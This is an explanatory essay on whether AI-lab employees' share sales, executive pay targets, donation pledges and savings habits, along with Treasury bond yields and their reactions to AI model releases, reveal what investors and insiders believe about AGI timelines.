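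Beliefs about AI can also lead an employee either to hold shares or to sell them. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 may hold her shares because she expects the price to soar, or sell them because she fears a disaster and wants to spend the money first. A colleague who thinks AGI is 30 years away may also sell, because he thinks the shares are overpriced.

Insider-trading law further weakens share sales as evidence of what employees believe. Anthropic's employees can't legally trade its listed shares on important information that the company hasn't made public, such as an unreleased model reaching AGI or failing badly. Executives at listed companies often schedule their sales in advance. Since 2023, US rules have made them wait at least 90 days after scheduling before the first sale, so a scheduled sale reflects what an executive believed at least three months earlier.

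It would be a stronger sign of doubt if many senior researchers sold as much as they were allowed soon after a disappointing training run, when most had rarely sold before and none had scheduled the sales in advance. Researchers who moved the money into other AI companies would show doubt about their own lab, while those who sold all their AI shares would show doubt about the technology, or at least its profits. If they also asked for cash instead of new equity grants, diversification alone would be a less convincing explanation, although a very cautious person might do the same.

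Anthropic's founders may sell up to 29% of their shares about 180 days after the IPO, in May 2027. At the IPO price, those shares would be worth about $5.7 billion per founder. Even a sale of that size would be ambiguous evidence of their beliefs about advanced AI, because they have promised to give away most of their wealth and may need to sell shares to do it.

### Musk's ten-year targets

Boards sometimes make an executive's pay depend on ambitious goals. Tesla's shareholders approved a package for Musk in November 2025 that could give him about 12% of the company over ten years. The board divided it into 12 parts. To earn all of them, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets, which include:

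- one million robotaxis in commercial operation;
- one million robots delivered;
- ten million subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software;
- a yearly profit of $400 billion, before interest, tax and some other costs.

The product targets need better AI but not AGI. A robotaxi only has to drive safely, and the robots count even if they perform only simple factory tasks. The profit target is more revealing, because Tesla made about $17 billion on that measure in 2024 and would find it hard to earn more than 20 times as much without robots that could replace a great many workers.

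SpaceX gave Musk about 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before its June 2026 IPO. Gerut reports that both awards depend on the company's market value, and that one also requires a human colony on Mars, while the other requires data centres in space. Together the awards could be worth $650–700 billion. The data-centre target rests on the assumption that demand for computing will outgrow what companies can easily build on Earth. That is consistent with a belief in advanced AI, but also with continued growth in today's products.

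These targets are poor evidence of what the boards expect, because a missed target costs shareholders nothing. A board that gave the Mars colony a 1% chance could offer the same award as one that gave it 50%. Musk also loses nothing by accepting a target he thinks is impossible.

The ten-year term provides almost no evidence about AI timelines. Tesla agreed to Musk's 2018 package long before the current AI boom, and that package also ran for ten years and had 12 parts. Stock options at US companies commonly last ten years too.

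Musk accepted the new package even though he can't sell any of its shares before 2033. Yet in January 2026 he said on a podcast that people need not worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because it wouldn't matter. If he expects money to become less important, he may want the shares for their votes. In October 2025, he told investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla without a strong influence over the company.

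### Giving up money

Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his.

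His refusal is unusually good evidence because he was ready to lose most of what he owned and had no reason to expect OpenAI to back down. But it was also a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a sceptic. He told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. If he expected money to be useful only in the other 30% of cases, losing $1.7 million would have felt like losing about $500,000. A colleague who saw no danger would have felt the full loss and gained less by speaking out.

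An employee might also refuse on principle to sign away the right to criticise a former employer, so the refusal is strong evidence that Kokotajlo sincerely distrusted OpenAI but much weaker evidence that he expected AGI by a particular date.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Fore estimates each founder's wealth at about $19.9 billion after the IPO, so each would keep about $4 billion. They would live almost as comfortably, and they would lose no power over Anthropic because their voting control doesn't depend on how many shares they own. Gerut notes that the pledges aren't legally binding.

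Amodei has linked the pledge to his fear that AI will concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society". He thinks people who profit from the boom should give away both wealth and power. But many rich people have made similar promises without expecting AGI.

The timing of the gifts could be stronger evidence of founders' beliefs about AI than the amounts. A founder who expects powerful AI within three years has good reason to give most of the money before then, while it can still affect how society prepares. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name were already in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors get a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the IPO price, or 2% of his holdings.

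A donation to a donor-advised fund is hard to undo, but the money can stay there for years before it reaches a charity. Many OpenAI employees put shares into these funds for the tax benefits, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. Large grants from Amodei's funds in 2027 would be better evidence of urgency than the transfers into them.

### Pensions and careers

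Retirement saving should reveal a belief in short timelines better than vesting does, because the wait is much longer. If there is a 20% chance each year of ruin or abundance, either of which would make a pension useless, a pension that starts in 30 years has about a 0.1% chance of being useful, compared with 55% if the yearly chance is 2%.

A few people have said that their expectations about AI affect how they save. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave the magazine a similar reason, but he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if people were still alive. Because the two expect different futures, a lack of retirement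 savings doesn't by itself show which future a person expects.

Students have made sacrifices too. Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes that she left because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She took a job at the Center for AI Safety. Leaving university is a bigger sacrifice than skipping a few years of pension payments, which a person can partly make up later, though the sacrifice is smaller if a job in the field is waiting.

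These are individual cases, and journalists look for striking ones. Some older evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe changes how larger groups save. In a 1993 paper based on a survey of Americans, Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod linked reduced fear of nuclear war to higher saving.

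## Do bond prices point to the same beliefs?

If enough people saved less because they expected AI either to make them rich or to kill them, lenders would have less to lend and interest rates would rise. Government bond prices are therefore a way to check for these beliefs outside the AI industry. Most buyers of government bonds have no inside knowledge of AI, and a US government bond pays the same amount whichever lab succeeds.

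The relevant measure is the real interest rate, the return a lender earns above inflation. Payments on the US Treasury's inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure long-term real rates.

### Why AGI should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that real interest rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly. Because rates were low at the time, the three concluded that AGI was probably decades away, unless investors were making a very large mistake.

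Suppose a woman spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $110,000 next year. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to her satisfaction, an extra dollar next year is worth about 91 cents to her now. She is also slightly impatient, so she will lend a dollar only if she gets back about $1.11 next year. If she sees a 5% chance that everyone will be dead by then, she will want about $1.17.

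The general rule is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in what people spend. ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of death, and σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about five points, so the rate would be about 8% even with 2% growth.

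Saving decisions can reflect the risk of extinction, even though nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. People benefit from their savings only if they survive to spend them, so a higher risk of extinction gives them more reason to spend now.

The predicted real rate depends heavily on σ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a range of estimates equivalent to a σ between 0.5 and 5, so growth of 10% could imply a real rate of anywhere from 6% to 51%.

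The paper also tests the link between growth and interest rates, using professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth over the next ten years. A June 2026 version reaches a similar conclusion, although some earlier studies by other economists found a weak or negative link. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at 30% a year, the pace Chow and his co-authors have in mind for transformative AI.

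Their evidence on fear of death comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

### What today's rates imply

In August 2026, the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since 2001, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) reports that the yield was still about 2.95% on 24 September. It had been 1.6% at the end of 2022.

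The current yield is almost exactly what the rule predicts for ordinary growth of 2% a year. But the rule would have predicted the same 3% in 2022, when the actual rate was much lower, so it can easily be wrong by more than a percentage point.

An error of that size matters because even a fairly large chance of AGI should have only a small effect on a 30-year bond. Suppose investors see an 80% chance that growth stays at 2% and a 20% chance that it jumps to 10% after ten years. In the second case, growth averages 7.3% over the 30 years and the rule gives a rate of 8.3%. The price today of a bond that pays $1 in 30 years is then

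0.8 × e^(−0.03 × 30) + 0.2 × e^(−0.083 × 30) ≈ $0.34,

which corresponds to a yield of about 3.6%. The yield rises by only 0.6 points because the bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people will still need the money.

| What investors believe | Predicted 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 3.0% |
| 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% after ten years | 3.6% |
| 20% chance that money becomes useless within 30 years | 3.7% |
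| Growth of 2%, with a 5% yearly chance of extinction | About 8% |
| Growth of 10% from now on | 11.0% |

So bond prices suggest that investors don't think explosive growth is nearly certain or that the yearly risk of extinction is high, but investors could still believe there is a 20% chance of either within 30 years.

Ten-year bonds are a better test of short timelines. Amodei thinks powerful AI could raise growth to 10%. If that happened after three years, growth would average 7.6% over the decade, and the rule would give a rate of 8.6%. The actual 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

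That yield has risen by 1.3 percentage points since the end of 2022. If nothing else had changed, a rise of that size would match a 12% chance that money becomes useless within ten years, but many other things have changed.

### What else has pushed rates up?

Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year rates between February and September 2026 was in real rates, so higher expected inflation explains little of it. Governments and AI companies were borrowing heavily. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice their total for all of 2025. It also gives a forecast US budget deficit of about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of the economy.

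The central banker Kevin Warsh blamed part of the rise in borrowing costs on the big AI spenders, telling reporters that "the competition for capital is real" (Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). If he is right, higher rates partly reflect the AI companies' own optimism, so they aren't independent evidence of what bond investors believe.

Strategists at the bank ING disagreed about the mechanism. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, and a larger share to inflation and deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The ordinary 30-year yield rose by about one percentage point between late February and early October. A fifth of that is about 0.2 points, the increase that Wachter and Wachter's model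 predicts when AI makes up 8% of the economy.

### Can investors bet on higher rates?

Someone who believes that AGI is near might still see no point in betting on it. If a contract paid $100 on the day after AGI made money useless, nobody would want it on the last day before the payout. So nobody would buy it the day before that to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to today.

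Betting that interest rates will rise is more promising, provided other people change their minds before AGI arrives. If the 30-year real yield rose from 3% to 5% over the next year, a 30-year TIPS that paid everything at maturity would lose about 41% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. But an investor who expects AGI soon may prefer AI shares, which can rise long before ordinary savers change their habits.

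Such an investor could save less instead, but one person hardly affects the world's supply of savings. The world saves more than $25 trillion a year, so even a billionaire who spent an extra $10 billion would reduce the total by less than 0.05%. Tens of millions of people would probably have to save less before interest rates rose noticeably.

Chow and colleagues reply that prices roughly reflect investors' beliefs in proportion to their wealth. If the owners of 10% of all wealth thought real rates should be 11% and everyone else thought 3%, the wealth-weighted average would be 3.8%. They estimated in 2023 that investors could gain $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone if its prices were wrong. Such a large potential gain is a good reason to think professional investors have considered the question, though it doesn't show that they have answered it correctly.

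### Could AGI lower interest rates?

People also save more when the future looks uncertain. Adding this effect to the rule gives

r = ρ + σg − σ²v/2,

where v is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely it might differ from the average. With ρ = 1%, σ = 2 and certain growth of 2%, the rate is 5%. If expected growth doubles to 4% but the standard deviation rises to 20 percentage points, the rate falls to 1%. An investor who expected AI to bring either great wealth or great hardship might therefore accept a lower rate than someone who expected nothing unusual.

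This makes bonds a particularly poor measure of fear of catastrophe. Suppose an investor sees a 5% chance of extinction next year and a separate 5% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income but leaves the government able to pay its debts. With σ = 1, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much as usual after the disaster and nothing after extinction. The two effects cancel, so the investor would accept the same interest rate as someone who saw no danger.

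Unequal gains from AI could also keep rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% but lowers the safe interest rate to nearly zero. In the model, wealth moves towards people who own risky assets, and workers who fear for their wages want more safe bonds.

Chow and colleagues think this objection is easy to overstate, because the wealthy minority would also want to save less and their decisions would affect the market more than other people's. They add that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefits throughout the economy. But Maresca shows that broad growth and low rates can coexist if the people who buy bonds gain little from AI.

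There are other exceptions. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, money may stay as useful as before even when everyone is rich. If people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise rates, but expecting a successful AGI would not.

### How bonds react to new AI models

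*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields change around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think AI will transform the economy, long-term bond prices should change around these dates.

Bond yields fell, though Chow and colleagues would expect them to rise. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline generally began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. METR, for example, received one OpenAI model a week before the public did.

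Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases into two groups: 17 around which the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and 13 around which it moved later. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only for the first group, which they treat as good news about the speed of progress.

Because bond yields move every day for many reasons, Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the result. In one test, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and counted how often yields moved as much as they did around the real releases. In another, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of seeing such a large change if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

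| Test | Releases | Three weeks before to three weeks after | Six weeks before to six weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Random dates | Good news | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Random dates | Bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Shifted yields | All up to July 2025 | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Shifted yields | Good news up to July 2025 | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one. The direction of the result stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases, so a single event, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank days before GPT-4's release, doesn't explain it.

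### Did investors lower their expectations?

Under a standard model with σ = 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. The second figure is twice the first because each point of growth changes the interest rate by two points when σ = 2.

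These effects look implausibly large when added up. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, most of the economy's usual 2%. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors must have started with a chance at least that high. But the 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, which seems too low if extreme outcomes alone were adding almost three points to it.

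Andrews and Farboodi also find direct evidence that beliefs about extreme outcomes weren't the only thing moving bond prices. Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more rose relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

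They discuss several other explanations for the falling yields:

- Good news about AI may threaten the incomes of people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's model.
- AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of what they gain, and their savings push rates down. Ricardo Caballero has proposed a model of this kind.
- Faster growth may bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, as Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue. But the price of insurance against a US government default shows no clear pattern around the releases.

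None of these explains why bad news did not raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the supposedly bad releases may have been mildly good news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

Nvidia's shares also showed no lasting response to either group, which is odd because AI affects the company's sales far more directly than it affects Treasury bonds. So the study is decent evidence that something moved bond prices around AI releases, but much weaker evidence that investors were revising their views on AGI.

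### Open models give the opposite result

Most of the models in that study are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added many open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were 0.13–0.18 percentage points lower three weeks after a closed release, but 0.11–0.15 points higher after an open one. The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero.

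The opposite reactions are hard to explain by changes in beliefs about AGI, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back, or between more and less capable models.

Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely or encourage more companies to borrow and build their own systems. The release dates might also have coincided with unrelated market movements. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, so the two papers don't fully agree on how much openness matters.

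### A low rate can still react to news

Yields can respond to AI news even if investors think AGI is unlikely. Suppose investors see a 7% chance that money becomes useless within 30 years, then lower it to 5% after a new model is released. The 30-year yield would fall by about 0.07 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi's method can detect changes of roughly this size when it averages over many releases, but the change would be barely visible in a yield of 3%.

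Yields can also fall around model releases while rising overall. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), about one percentage point higher than at the end of 2022. If the new models lowered yields over those three years, other forces raised them by more.

The bond market's reaction to a single event is almost impossible to interpret. Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November 2026, the same day Christiano warned of an AI takeover, and the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines a day later. The ordinary 30-year yield rose by at least 0.18 points by 13 November. By 23 November it had fallen by the same amount, and Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reported six straight days of declines. The first week alone might have suggested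 that investors had taken the warnings seriously.

### Do AI insiders know something bond investors don't?

AI companies are spending as though they expect enormous profits, while bond yields suggest that investors expect fairly ordinary growth. Insiders could be acting on private knowledge of AGI, but the two groups may also agree. The five big US spenders need their new equipment to earn about $670 billion a year, roughly 2% of the US economy. Bond investors could expect the companies to earn that much and still have no reason to demand a much higher interest rate.

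The gap would be more puzzling if AI executives' boldest forecasts were the reason for the spending. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). Perhaps bond investors know about those expectations but don't believe them, or believe them but expect the gains to go to other people.

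Even insiders who were certain that AGI was coming could barely move bond prices. Anthropic's seven founders are together worth about $140 billion, mostly in shares they can't yet sell, while the US government debt market is worth around $30 trillion. Bond prices would therefore look much the same whether the founders had secret evidence or were too optimistic.

Many bond owners, like the pension funds that buy century bonds, aren't expressing a view on growth either. Kotok describes how the Treasury tried in September to buy back as much as $6 billion of long-term bonds but failed because too few owners offered to sell. He speculates that many held the bonds to match payments they owed decades later.

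A better test would be how bond yields change when insiders' private information becomes public. If a lab published convincing evidence that its AI could replace most researchers, and 10-year real yields then rose by a percentage point or more and stayed there, bond investors probably hadn't known what the lab knew. A small change would be harder to interpret, because investors might already have expected the news, or might have thought it would make only the lab's owners rich.
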